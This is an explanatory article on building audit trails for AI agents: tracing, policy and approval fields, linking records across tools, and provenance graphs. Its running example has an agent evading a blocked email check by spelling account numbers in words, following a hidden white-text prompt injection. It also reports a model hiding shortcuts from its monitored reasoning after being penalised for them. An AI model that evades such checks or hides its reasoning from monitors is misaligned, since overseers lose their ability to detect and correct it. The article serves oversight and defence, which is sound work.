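# Designing audit trails for AI agents that reviewers will actually use

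## What an audit trail for an AI agent is and who reads it

An audit trail for an AI agent is the stored record of what the agent did, on whose authority, and using what information. It exists so that people who don't operate the agent can later establish what happened and whether the rules permitted it. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) quotes, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime.

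An agent here means a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. The model itself only produces text. To get something from outside, such as a customer's purchase history, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs (arguments). The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, carries out or refuses the request and passes the result back as text. The model then picks its next step. A run is everything from the initial instruction to the last action. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, gives emailing a colleague and completing a financial transaction as examples of what an agent can do for its user.

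An investigator can learn a good deal about what a conventional program did by reading its code, because the program follows steps its programmers wrote. An AI agent chooses its steps as it runs. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that the same request can lead to different sequences of tools from one run to the next, with detours after failures and helper agents that nobody planned for. An investigator therefore has to rely mostly on the record to learn what happened in a particular run.

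*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an incident that could happen at any large company. An agent reads customer records and drafts an email, but a policy check in the runtime blocks it. The agent rewrites the email, an employee approves the new version, and the agent sends it. A day later, the recipient tells the company that the email contained information that should have stayed private.

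Suppose the company's agent makes 1,000,000 runs a month and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, leak customer data. Reviewing each run for just one minute would take nearly 17,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about a hundred people. Few companies would pay for that, so software has to choose most of what people look at, and the records have to make sense to someone who knows nothing about the run beforehand.

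### Log lines, spans and traces

The simplest kind of record is a log line, a line of text with a time stamp that a program writes when something happens:

`2026-11-12 14:09:02 send_email status=ok`

This line is accurate but nearly useless to anyone investigating the leak, because it doesn't link to the customer records the agent read beforehand. The company's agent also starts a new run every two or three seconds, so if runs last a few minutes, lines from dozens of them are mixed together in the same file.

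Google had this problem with web search long before there were agents. Answering one query could take thousands of machines and many separate services, and an engineer who knew only that a query was slow could not easily tell which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built in response. Other researchers had tried to infer statistically which records belonged together, an approach that works on any system but needs a lot of data to become accurate. Dapper instead tags every record with an identifier that links it to the original request. The tagging has to be built into the programs, but Google could confine that work to a few shared libraries because nearly all its programs used them.

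Dapper's basic record is the span, which covers one unit of work and holds a name, a start time, an end time and any notes that developers choose to add. Every span has a span identifier of its own and, unless it is the root where the request began, a parent identifier that points to the span that caused it. All the spans of one request share a trace identifier, and together they form the trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents keep this model. An `invoke_agent` span stands at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The leaked email might leave this trace, with shortened identifiers and the start time of each span:

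```
trace 4b1f
span 01  parent --  14:02:10  invoke_agent customer-mail
    span 02  parent 01  14:02:10  chat
    span 03  parent 01  14:02:14  execute_tool read_customer_records
        span 04  parent 03  14:02:14  database query
    span 05  parent 01  14:02:15  chat
    span 06  parent 01  14:02:24  execute_tool send_email   (error)
    span 07  parent 01  14:02:25  chat
    span 08  parent 01  14:09:01  execute_tool send_email
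```

The indentation shows only each span's parent. Span 04 sits under span 03 because the call to read customer records caused the database query. A reader who knows the story can work out that the model planned the task in span 02, wrote its draft in span 05 and rewrote it in span 07.

The tree's branches show which piece of work started which, but they don't show which information influenced which, and that gap matters a great deal for agents. The draft in span 05 depended on the records from span 03, yet span 05's parent is span 01. Nian and colleagues observe that an investigator has to infer such dependencies, because a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

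### Debugging, live monitoring and auditing

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, distinguishes telemetry (the raw traces, logs and metrics) from observability, the ability to use telemetry to answer questions about the agent. The distinction is useful because people use the same telemetry to answer very different questions.

Someone debugging an agent wants to know why a run behaved as it did. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with a typical case in which an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The cause could be the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries. The person debugging usually knows the system well and can stop once the fault is gone.

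Live monitoring is for spotting problems that somebody should stop right away. A rough assessment within a minute is more useful than an exact one next week, but too many false alarms wear out the people who receive them.

An auditor asks what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Auditors review events after the fact, did not build the system, and may have reason to doubt the people who did. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, research on agent observability has served the engineers who operate agents but has not supplied what independent review requires.

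Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it requires that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats auditability as a principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

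A company can commission an audit the morning after an incident, but it can't make the previous day's run auditable, because nobody can add a field that the runtime never captured.

Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible audit must establish five things: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. They derived this list by reasoning about what a verdict must contain. They have tested parts of the scheme with their own tools but have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

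Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that accountability also requires someone who can question the actor, judge its conduct and require a correction. A log is only evidence within that procedure. In the case of the leaked email, Nian and colleagues' standard is met once an auditor can establish the violation and who was responsible for it. Shi and DiFranzo would also want the customer to have somewhere to complain.

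### Four people read the same trace

The on-call engineer reads the audit trail to find out what broke. This reader comes from site reliability engineering, in which software engineers run large online services and write programs to do what system administrators used to do by hand. Google's *Introduction* to the subject calls it "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team."

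Suppose this engineer gets a complaint that the run took almost seven minutes. The trace shows her that the first attempt to send the email failed, and that the model tried again and succeeded. Nearly all the delay falls between the rewrite and the second attempt, when neither the model nor any tool was working, so the run must have been waiting for something outside. No component is broken, so she closes the ticket. Dapper's designers had readers like her in mind, and about 200 Google engineers used its interface on a typical weekday.

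A security analyst looking at the same trace asks whether this was an attack. One of the customer records might have contained a planted instruction to include other people's details in the reply. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The trace can contain the same spans in the same order whether an attacker caused the email or the model made a mistake. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs the text that the agent read, and probably a list of other runs that read the same record.

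Bare traces have some value for security. Sigelman and colleagues report that Google could use Dapper to check whether programs authenticated and encrypted their traffic properly, and whether systems holding sensitive data were communicating with components they shouldn't. Spans make it easy to check rules about which components may contact each other, but not to check the content of an email.

The compliance auditor wants to know who allowed it, and the trace that works for the engineer doesn't tell him. He can see that the first attempt to send ended in an error, but not that a policy check caused it, which policy that was, or what the blocked draft contained. The only sign that an employee approved the second version is a gap of six and a half minutes. Nian and colleagues use this same sequence to argue that, without a record of the block, the retry and the approval, an auditor cannot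 distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the policy. The trace could contain even less if the runtime refuses a call before starting the tool, because it may then never write span 06.

This can happen even at a careful company. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list eight attributes for a tool call, including the tool's name and the type of any error. The call's arguments, which would include the email's recipient and body, are recorded only if the company turns them on, and the same is true of the result. No attribute covers a policy decision or an approval. There are good reasons to leave content out, chiefly that it is bulky and often sensitive. Dapper stored no message content either, because Google did not want engineers to read private data while investigating a slow response.

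Collecting more traces of this kind would not help the auditor. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a record against a rule gives one of three results: complied, violated, or undecidable. The result is undecidable if a field the rule depends on is missing from every step that could have settled the matter, however many events the log holds. They say this is not a deep result, but it means that a company can store every span of all 1,000,000 runs and still be unable to tell whether anyone approved any of the emails.

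A field for approvals would help, and proposals such as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) include one among the items to record. But the auditor would also want to know who filled it in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* warns that the agent being controlled often records its own approvals.

Authority is also hard to recover from the structure of a trace. If the agent is working for two employees at once, the spans for the email may look the same whichever of them gave the instruction. Mishra and Sharad prove that when telemetry does not record which grant of authority each action fell under, at least two assignments of actions to grants fit the same data, so nobody can work out the right one afterwards. (Their worked example is faulty because its two assignments are identical, but the proof does not depend on it.) The runtime therefore has to record the authority for each action when the action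 happens.

The safety researcher cares less about this particular email than about how often the model does this. When a check blocks an agent's message, the agent may rewrite it to remove the customer's data, as the company wants, or rephrase it until the check no longer catches it. One trace is not enough to tell which the model usually does. She needs the blocked attempts from many runs, including runs where nothing leaked, along with the model version. She also needs the total number of runs, because 100 leaks in 5,000 runs is much worse than 100 in 1,000,000. A system that keeps only a small sample of its traces, as Dapper did, may suit the engineer but leave the researcher with almost no cases to count.

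Public material about agents mostly addresses what engineers need. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources, and 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only 4 clearly showed whether the component that checks the agent's work is independent of the agent, and only one showed how an affected person could challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail and could count only what is public, so companies may have controls that they haven't described publicly.

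Storing a full trace and showing it to everyone can expose private data, but a short summary can omit the detail someone needs to dispute a decision. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for separate readers, all tied to the same action identifier and underlying record. The customer whose data went out in the email may never need to see a span. Their view could show only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a correction.

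## What to record about each action

The trace of the leaked email lacked what the auditor, the analyst and the researcher needed, mainly because nobody had set up the runtime to record it. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes eight fields for every action an agent takes or attempts. An action can be a tool call, a decision at an approval step, a request to another agent, or an outside effect such as a changed file. The recorder intercepts tool calls in the runtime, so a company can add it without changing the agent's logic.

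### Eight fields for one email

The fields for the two attempts to send the email might look like the example below, which uses invented details. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from content, and it changes if the content changes.

| Field | Blocked attempt | Approved attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | `send_email` to customer A, with the text of draft 1 | `send_email` to customer A, with the text of draft 2 |
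| Policy evaluation | Outgoing-data rule, version 12: deny | Outgoing-data rule, version 12: escalate to a person |
| Human approval | No request to anyone | Employee 311, at 14:08:57, with the text on her screen |
| Execution | Nothing ran | Exact recipient, subject and body that the runtime passed to the mail server |
| Effects | Error message to the model; no email left | Mail server accepted the message |
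| Context provenance | Customer records from span 03, with their hash; production system | The same records, plus the error message from the blocked attempt |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, the email tool and the loaded packages | The same |
| Delegation provenance | No other agent involved | No other agent involved |

The intent field holds the tool and arguments that the model proposed, but not why it proposed them. The execution field holds what the runtime dispatched, which can differ. For example, if the model addresses an email to a mailing list and the runtime expands the list to 40 people, the intent field holds one address and the execution field holds 40. If one of those people complains, an auditor can tell that the model did not choose that person individually.

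The policy field records the checks that ran, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the policy in force. Companies tend to tighten a rule after an incident, and without the version an auditor could test an email sent in November against a rule that took effect in December.

The approval field may be the most useful one in this case, because an employee approved the email and it leaked anyway. The field records her identity, the time, and the prompt she saw. If her screen showed the whole draft, she overlooked the problem, but if it showed only "Reply to customer A, 140 words", she couldn't have caught it, and the company should fix the screen. *Agent Flight Recorder* also recommends a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. This would make it hard to pass off approval of one draft as approval of another, or to forge one.

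The effects field records only what the runtime can observe, such as a return value, a changed file or an error. If the agent tells its user that it has removed all private details, that statement is not an effect.

The security analyst was missing context provenance. It covers the sources the agent retrieved, with hashes of their content, any earlier tool outputs it used, and whether it was working in development, testing or production. The analyst can use the hashes to find other runs that read the same text.

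Code provenance lets an investigator check whether the leaks began with a new release of the email tool. Its definition covers the agent software, the tool wrappers and the loaded packages, but not the model. Many companies use a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so they can't hash it and would need to record its name and version instead. Without these, the safety researcher can't compare leak rates between models.

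The delegation field has a similar gap. It holds the requesting agent's identity, a pointer to that agent's record, and the scope of the authority it passed on. The definition has no obvious place for a person, such as the employee who gave the customer-mail agent its task. A company should widen the field to include people, because nobody can reliably work out afterwards whose authority an action fell under.

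The recorder captures only what passes through it, and its designers state that completeness is not a goal. An agent that can run arbitrary commands might send an email without calling the email tool, and the recorder could miss it. Many fields will also be blank. When the designers replayed five real traces from a coding agent, none of the 38 events involved an approval or a delegation. A blank approval field could mean that the action needed no approval, that nobody gave one, or that the recorder failed, so the runtime should write "not required" or "not given" in the first two cases.

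### Measuring how much a record can prove

Nian and colleagues define two measures for each of the five things an audit must establish, rather than prescribing a list of fields. A company can use these measures to score whatever record it has. The bare trace of the leaked email is a convenient test case for them.

The action recoverability dimension covers the steps a policy might apply to, including tool calls, database queries and approvals. The run had five such steps: the call to read customer records, the database query it ran, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final email. The trace has some record of every step except the approval, so the action coverage rate is 80%.

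That figure doesn't measure how complete each entry is, so a log can cover every action while leaving out nearly all the necessary fields. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields preserved in each recorded step. If an auditor needs the tool's name, the time, the arguments and the result to reconstruct a call, a log with only names and times scores 50%.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run. One measure of it is phase coverage, the share of phases that an auditor can both detect and identify. The run has five phases: drafting, a blocked attempt, rewriting, approval and sending. The trace shows the drafting, rewriting and sending, but the block looks like any other error and the approval appears only as a gap, so phase coverage is 60%. A companion measure, gap burden, adds up the missing phases by number of steps or by duration. Here it is only two steps but about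 six and a half minutes, in a run that lasted almost seven.

These lifecycle measures depend on knowing which phases occurred. An auditor who finds no approval in a record can't tell whether the approval never happened or just wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

Policy checkability is the share of a company's rules that an auditor can decide from the record. Suppose the company has four rules:

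- The agent may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may make no more than ten tool calls in a run.
- Each email may have only one recipient.
- Sending customer data needs prior approval.

The bare trace is enough to settle the first two. The company could settle the third by turning on argument recording, which would raise the score from 50% to 75%, but the fourth needs new fields. The other measure is the delay between a violation and when the record is good enough to establish it. If approvals reach the trail through a nightly import, that delay can be most of a day.

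Responsibility attribution means tracing an action from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. For the final email, the chain runs from the email tool to the agent to the employee who gave it the task. Attribution completeness counts only actions with a full chain, so the email would not count if its trace ended at the agent. Attribution depth is the average length of the recovered chains, and the email's full chain has two links.

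The four levels of evidence integrity, from weakest to strongest, are no protection, append-only storage, chained hashes, and digital signatures. The accompanying measure is the time needed to verify the record.

Under this definition, a run is auditable if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds the company has chosen. The other three, detection delay, attribution depth and verification time, describe how good or how laborious an audit would be. Nian and colleagues offer no evidence on where to set the thresholds, and some of the averages can mislead. If a run has 100 policy-relevant steps and its record lacks only the approval, its action coverage is 99%, yet nobody can tell whether the agent had permission to send the email. A company would do better to start with its rules and then work out which fields they require.

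### Why more events can't replace a missing field

To apply the rule "sending customer data needs prior approval", an auditor has to know that the agent sent an email, that the email contained customer data, when it went out, and whether someone had approved it by then. Let $F$ be the set of fields that hold these facts. Let $S$ be the steps that could supply them, which are the attempts to send and any approval steps. For each step $s$, let $R(s)$ be the set of fields about it that the record preserves. The auditor can reach a verdict of "complied" or "violated" only if

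$$F \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S} R(s)$$

That is, each necessary field has to appear in the record of at least one relevant step. In the bare trace, no step has an approval field, so the combined set on the right lacks one too. The condition therefore fails, and the verdict is "undecidable". Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help, because combining any number of sets without an approval field gives another set without one. This argument is the whole proof of Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents*.

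The proposition is slightly too strict for rules that contain a condition. If the record shows that an email contained no customer data, the agent complied with this rule whether or not anyone approved the email. To check this rule, reviewers therefore need the approval field only for emails that contained customer data, including all 100 leaks.

The condition is also too weak, because a record can hold every necessary field and still not answer the auditor's question. Suppose the trail shows that employee 311 approved a message at 14:08:57 but not which message. All the fields are present, yet the auditor can't tell whether she approved the draft that was sent. The approval needs to identify the exact text, for instance by its hash.

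The rule also depends on somebody deciding what counts as customer data. A runtime can do this mechanically by treating every email the agent writes after reading customer records as containing customer data, though this will flag many harmless emails. Nian and colleagues leave open how to check a rule like "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", which depends on what the email means.

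With all eight fields filled in, the verdict on the leaked email would be "complied", because the agent asked for approval and the email went out only after an employee gave it. The data still reached someone who should not have had it. To find out why, an auditor has to read the draft and the approval prompt, so a trail of only verdicts and identifiers would not be enough.

### What OpenTelemetry records and leaves out

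A company that installs standard tracing will probably get fields chosen for debugging. Anthropic's guide to monitoring agents built with its software kit lists what a company needs to see: which tools the agents called, how long model requests took, how many tokens (the units of text that suppliers bill for) they used, and where failures occurred. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover all of this and give each attribute a standard name and a requirement level. Attributes marked "opt-in" stay off until someone turns them on.

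| | Calls to the model | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, where available | Type of operation, supplier, model requested, model that answered, token counts, settings, reason the model stopped, type of error | Tool's name, type and description, call identifier, type of error |
| Opt-in | System instructions, messages to the model, messages from the model, tool definitions | Arguments, result |
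| No attribute | Whose authority the call fell under | Authority, approval, policy verdict and version, refusal before execution |

The span for the whole agent also records the agent's name, identifier and version when the software has them. These defaults are better than the flight recorder's eight fields for recording which model answered.

The blanks in the bottom row reflect a gap in more than one document. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the registry of attributes for this area, listed 50 current attributes as of June 2026, and none is for an approval, a grant of authority or a refused attempt. The nearest are four attributes for evaluations, which record a name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. A company could use these for policy verdicts, but they are meant for grading a model's response on qualities such as relevance, and none records the policy version or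 the approver's identity.

OpenTelemetry leaves content off by default because it can be bulky and sensitive, because regulations may restrict it, and because people with access to operational data often aren't allowed to see users' data. Companies that want the content can put it directly in the spans, which the conventions describe as suitable for testing environments, for example. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the conventions recommend keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the span.

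The separate store also helps an audit because, under the conventions, software set up to upload the content should do so whether or not the system keeps the trace. A company that keeps one trace in a hundred could therefore still have the text of every email. It would have to design the references itself, though, because a common way to write them is planned but not yet part of the conventions.

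In the leaked email case, turning on recording of arguments and results would let the auditor see the customer records the agent read and the email it sent. She could also see the blocked draft if the runtime wrote a span for that attempt, but she still wouldn't know who approved each action.

The conventions are also unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. They were still marked "Development" there in August and had no official release. This matters more for an audit trail than for debugging, because auditors may need to search records that are several years old. OpenTelemetry has already replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and removed the original attributes for prompts and completions. It also tells makers of older recording software to keep emitting the old names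 until a user asks for the new ones, so one company can have both in use. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace would help later auditors work out which names to search for.

Suppliers are adopting the conventions anyway. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic announced a public beta that exports traces from agents on its platform to any OpenTelemetry tool. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) promises a standard trace of every agent turn, model call and tool use, with latency, token counts and identifiers. It advises companies to review an agent's traces and widen its access as it proves reliable. The advice is sensible, but a reviewer deciding whether to widen an agent's access would want to know how often the runtime refused the agent's requests, and the conventions provide no standard place to record that.

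The agreed attributes are limited, but the format can carry much more. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes an audit trail for its assistants in Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook that includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. Companies can also define their own attributes for approvals and policy verdicts. Their auditors will understand these attributes, though other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

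Recording the extra fields adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested their own program, Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs. It records the full arguments, the output and the policy decision, and it logs blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. However, it captured only part of the responsibility chain, usually the immediate executor but not everyone upstream.

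Storage is not much of an obstacle either. In tests on artificial events, *Agent Flight Recorder* reports 476 bytes for an event with the eight fields, against 272 bytes for a plain log entry. If each of the company's 1,000,000 monthly runs contained ten actions, the difference would be about two gigabytes a month, which costs almost nothing to store. Real emails and customer records would take far more space than the artificial ones, but the fields the auditor missed most (the approver's identity, the verdict and the policy version) would still take only a few dozen bytes.

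### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Even when complete, these fields don't show why the agent rewrote the email as it did. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text might explain the change. Suppose the model wrote, after the block, that the check seemed to look for account numbers and that it would spell this one out in words. The safety researcher would then have direct evidence that the model was evading the check. With only the eight fields, she has to infer the purpose of the change from the two drafts.

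*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves this text out. It argues that reasoning varies too much between suppliers and model versions to be a stable thing to record, that recording it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that suppliers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

The point about stability is a good reason not to let any rule depend on the reasoning, but a weaker reason not to store it, since investigators routinely use emails and chat messages that have no fixed format. The privacy concern is serious, because a model working on customer records will probably repeat parts of them in its reasoning. But the email drafts carry the same risk, and the recorder keeps those, encrypted if the company chooses. A company bound by a contractual ban on storing the reasoning would have to leave it out.

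People who want to keep an agent's reasoning consider it the best available evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Actions alone often have several possible explanations. An agent that deletes a file may have misread its instructions, followed a planted instruction, or tried to remove evidence. Reasoning can also reveal a plan that the agent never carried out, which would not appear in its tool calls. OpenTelemetry's registry includes a count of the tokens a model used for reasoning, which helps track spending but doesn't show what the agent intended or planned.

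The text's usefulness depends on whether models write down what actually drives their behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but that did not mean it took fewer of them. The share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

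Anyone who measured the model's behaviour by searching its reasoning for shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. But the penalty had made the reasoning less informative, and a reader could not have known this from the text. Even before the penalty took effect, the model did not mention some of its shortcuts.

This was a single accident in the training of one model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often deployed agents hide what they are doing. It does show that a model's reasoning is much more useful for raising suspicion about an agent than for clearing it. If a model writes that it is going to get around a check, an investigator has good reason to look closely at what it did next. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the investigator learns much less, and even less if training penalised the model for what it wrote there. The company running the agent usually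 can't tell from its own records whether training did this, and would have to ask the supplier.

Another risk is that developers will train the next version of a model not to write the kind of reasoning that reviewers flagged as suspicious. They would then be doing deliberately what Google did by accident. The reasoning would look cleaner with each version, but the behaviour might not change.

Where the law and the supplier's contract allow it, the reasoning should probably be stored separately from the eight fields. It can share the action's identifier but be kept for less time and be open to fewer readers. The record should also state whether the text is complete, a summary or missing, because some suppliers don't release the full version. Reviewers should base their verdicts on the actions rather than the reasoning. In the leaked email case, a line in the reasoning about spelling out account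 numbers would lead the investigator to compare the two drafts with version 12 of the outgoing-data rule. If the number appears in digits in the first draft and in words in the second, the drafts alone establish the evasion.

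## Linking records across tool calls and agents

An investigator can compare the two drafts only after finding both and confirming that they belong to the same run. This is hard because the leaked email involved at least four programs that each write their own records: the runtime, the tool that reads customer records, the database behind it and the mail tool. Different teams or companies may operate them. To join these records into one trace, the programs have to pass an identifier along with the work.

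### How an identifier travels with a request

OpenTelemetry and many other tracing tools use a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a short line of text, `traceparent`, that a program attaches to each request it sends. When the tool that reads customer records queries the database, the line might be:

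`traceparent: 00-4b1f9c02e7d84a6fb35d10c8729ea641-03a97be2410c5df8-01`

The `00` at the start is the format version. The long string after it is the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the run (`4b1f` was its shortened form). The next string is the parent identifier, which refers to the sender's span, here span 03. The `01` at the end is the sampled flag and means the sender may have recorded its own part of the work.

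The database, or the tracing software attached to it, then does the following:

1. It checks that both identifiers are valid.
2. It keeps the trace identifier and creates a new span identifier, 04, for its own work.
3. It records span 04 with span 03 as the parent.
4. If it calls another program, it sends a new `traceparent` line with the same trace identifier, but with 04 in place of 03.

If the line is missing or malformed, the database starts a new trace. The run then splits into two traces that each look complete, so an investigator may not notice that anything is missing.

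The sampled flag helps programs record the same runs. W3C treats it as a recommendation because the sender may have a bug, abuse the flag, or send more requests than the receiver can record. An auditor who sees that the flag is set (`01`) therefore can't assume that the database recorded its part of the run.

A companion line, `tracestate`, can hold up to 32 entries of tracing products' own data. W3C forbids personal information in either line, so a company should put the name of the employee who gave the agent its task in the record of the action instead.

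The identifier also has to stay with the work inside each program, where work often waits in a queue or moves between threads (lines of work that run in parallel). Google's Dapper attaches its identifiers to the thread and stores them with any work the program postpones. Even so, Sigelman and colleagues counted 73 applications, out of thousands, whose developers had to pass the identifiers on by hand. Google had the advantage of shared libraries, so a company that assembles its agent from several suppliers' parts will probably have more gaps.

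### Crossing a tool server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for messages between an agent's runtime and a tool server, the program that offers the tools. Some tool servers run on the same machine as the agent and receive no web requests, so there is no web header to hold the identifier. It goes inside the message instead. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves a place for it in a part of the message called `_meta`. The main parts of the request to send the second draft could look like this:

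```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": { "to": "customer A", "body": "(draft 2)" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent":
        "00-4b1f9c02e7d84a6fb35d10c8729ea641-08e16b7d2fa4930c-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The model chose the tool and wrote the arguments, but the runtime added the `_meta` part, so a model that follows a planted instruction ordinarily can't change the identifier.

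Both sides have to use the same field name. The Model Context Protocol proposal that settled the names warns that traces would break if some developers added a prefix to `traceparent` and others didn't.

The July 2026 version of the protocol makes these identifiers more important because it removed sessions. A tool server must now treat each request independently, even if several arrive over the same connection. Investigators could previously have grouped some requests by session number, but can no longer rely on that.

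If a tool needs an answer from a person, such as a confirmation, the server ends the first request with the result `input_required`. The runtime collects the answer and makes the call again, so sending one email can take two requests. Unless the runtime records that the second request continues the first, an auditor may think the agent tried to send two emails.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project said in announcing this version that a trace can follow a tool call through the tool server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree. This works only if the software on both sides supports it. By default, the two sides produce separate traces, according to Langfuse, a tracing product. The protocol's Ruby toolkit delivers the trace identifiers intact but, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* page, leaves developers to connect them to their tracing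 software. The Python package passes them on automatically from version 2, according to the documentation of Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. A company can check its setup by sending one test email and seeing whether the tool server's spans appear under the runtime's.

The trace may also contain the names of the runtime and the tool server, but each side reports its own name and the Model Context Protocol doesn't verify it. The protocol's specification advises developers not to base security decisions on these names. The runtime should also record the address it connected to, because any server can report the name "company-mail".

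### An instruction hidden in a complaint

Suppose that the links all work and the leak happened as follows. Several customers are waiting for the same late delivery. One of them, customer C, uploads a complaint to the delivery's file. He hides an instruction in it, in white text on a white background, for whoever replies to list the account numbers of everyone affected. He hopes to receive the list himself. But an employee asks the agent to write to customer A about the delivery, and the agent finds the complaint while reading the records.

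The model follows the instruction in draft 1. After the block, it follows the instruction again in draft 2, where it spells out the account numbers in words. The instruction reaches the email in three steps: draft 1, draft 2 and the sending.

The spans that matter here sit in the call tree like this:

```
01 invoke_agent customer-mail
    03 execute_tool read_customer_records
    05 chat   (draft 1)
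    07 chat   (draft 2)
    08 execute_tool send_email
```

The security analyst wants to know where the instruction came from. She follows the parent identifier from the email in span 08 to span 01 and learns only that the customer-mail agent sent the email, which she already knew. She does not reach span 03, where the complaint entered the run, because it is on a different branch.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with no attacker. A booking agent reads a price, reserves a room and confirms the booking, but the price changes before the confirmation. The trace shows three steps in a sensible order but doesn't show that the confirmation depended on an outdated price.

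### Drawing the provenance graph

To trace the instruction, the analyst needs a record of which texts went into each step and which came out. W3C has had a general model for such records since 2013, called PROV (short for provenance). It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a document, a database record or an email.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
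- An agent is someone or something that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity.

In PROV, an "agent" can be a person or an organisation as well as an AI agent. PROV also names the relations between these types: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. These relations all point backwards in time, from a result to its source.

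*PROV-AGENT* (Souza et al., 2025) extends PROV to AI agents in scientific workflows. It represents the AI agent as a PROV agent, calls to models and tools as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. A scientist can then trace a result through both the agent's decisions and the ordinary computations around them.

A company that already has traces has most of the activities, because nearly every span is one, but it still needs the entities. The runtime can supply them because it assembles the model's context (the text it reads) before each call. It gives each piece of text an identifier, such as a hash, and lists it in the span of every call that used that text. A run with ten model calls that each use 20 pieces of text lists 200 identifiers. At 32 bytes each, that adds 6.4 gigabytes a month for 1,000,000 runs.

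The provenance graph for the leaked email, reading backwards from the result, would be:

```
email to customer A
  generated by span 08 (send_email)
    used draft 2
      generated by span 07 (chat)
        used error message
          generated by span 06 (blocked send_email)
        used draft 1
          generated by span 05 (chat)
            used the employee's task
            used the output of span 02 (chat)
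            used customer records      (from span 03)
            used complaint             (from span 03)
              attributed to customer C
        used everything that span 05 used
```

The analyst can now trace the email back through draft 2 and draft 1 to the texts the agent used to write them. There are only a few of these texts, so she reads them all and finds the instruction in the complaint. The graph also records that customer C uploaded the complaint.

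She can then search from the complaint to every run that read it. If those runs caused 12 of the month's 100 leaks, she has probably found a shared cause for those 12, though the other 88 need another explanation. She can also find runs that read the complaint and leaked nothing, and these may show which safeguards worked.

*Agent Flight Recorder* includes a small test of such searches. Its designers planted a prompt injection in an artificial log and asked which document had introduced it, what the agent did next, which policy check ran, and whether one agent had delegated the harmful action to another. A text search for the policy check returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. A text search for the delegation returned 13 entries, again with one relevant. The designers wrote both the incidents and the questions, and compared their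 system with plain logs rather than a mature audit product, so the test shows little about how much time a real investigator would save.

### What the graph can't establish

A text can be in the model's context without affecting what the model writes. The graph shows that span 05 used the complaint, but it shows the same for the customer records and the employee's task. The model might have listed the account numbers even without the complaint, perhaps because it misunderstood the task. Each chat span combines all its inputs, and the runtime can't determine which ones affected the output.

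Zhao proposes marking every link with the kind of evidence behind it:

- A link is *observed* if the trace itself shows the access, for example when two steps edit the same named file.
- It is *declared* if extra logging recorded what the step read or wrote. The runtime's lists of texts would give links of this kind.
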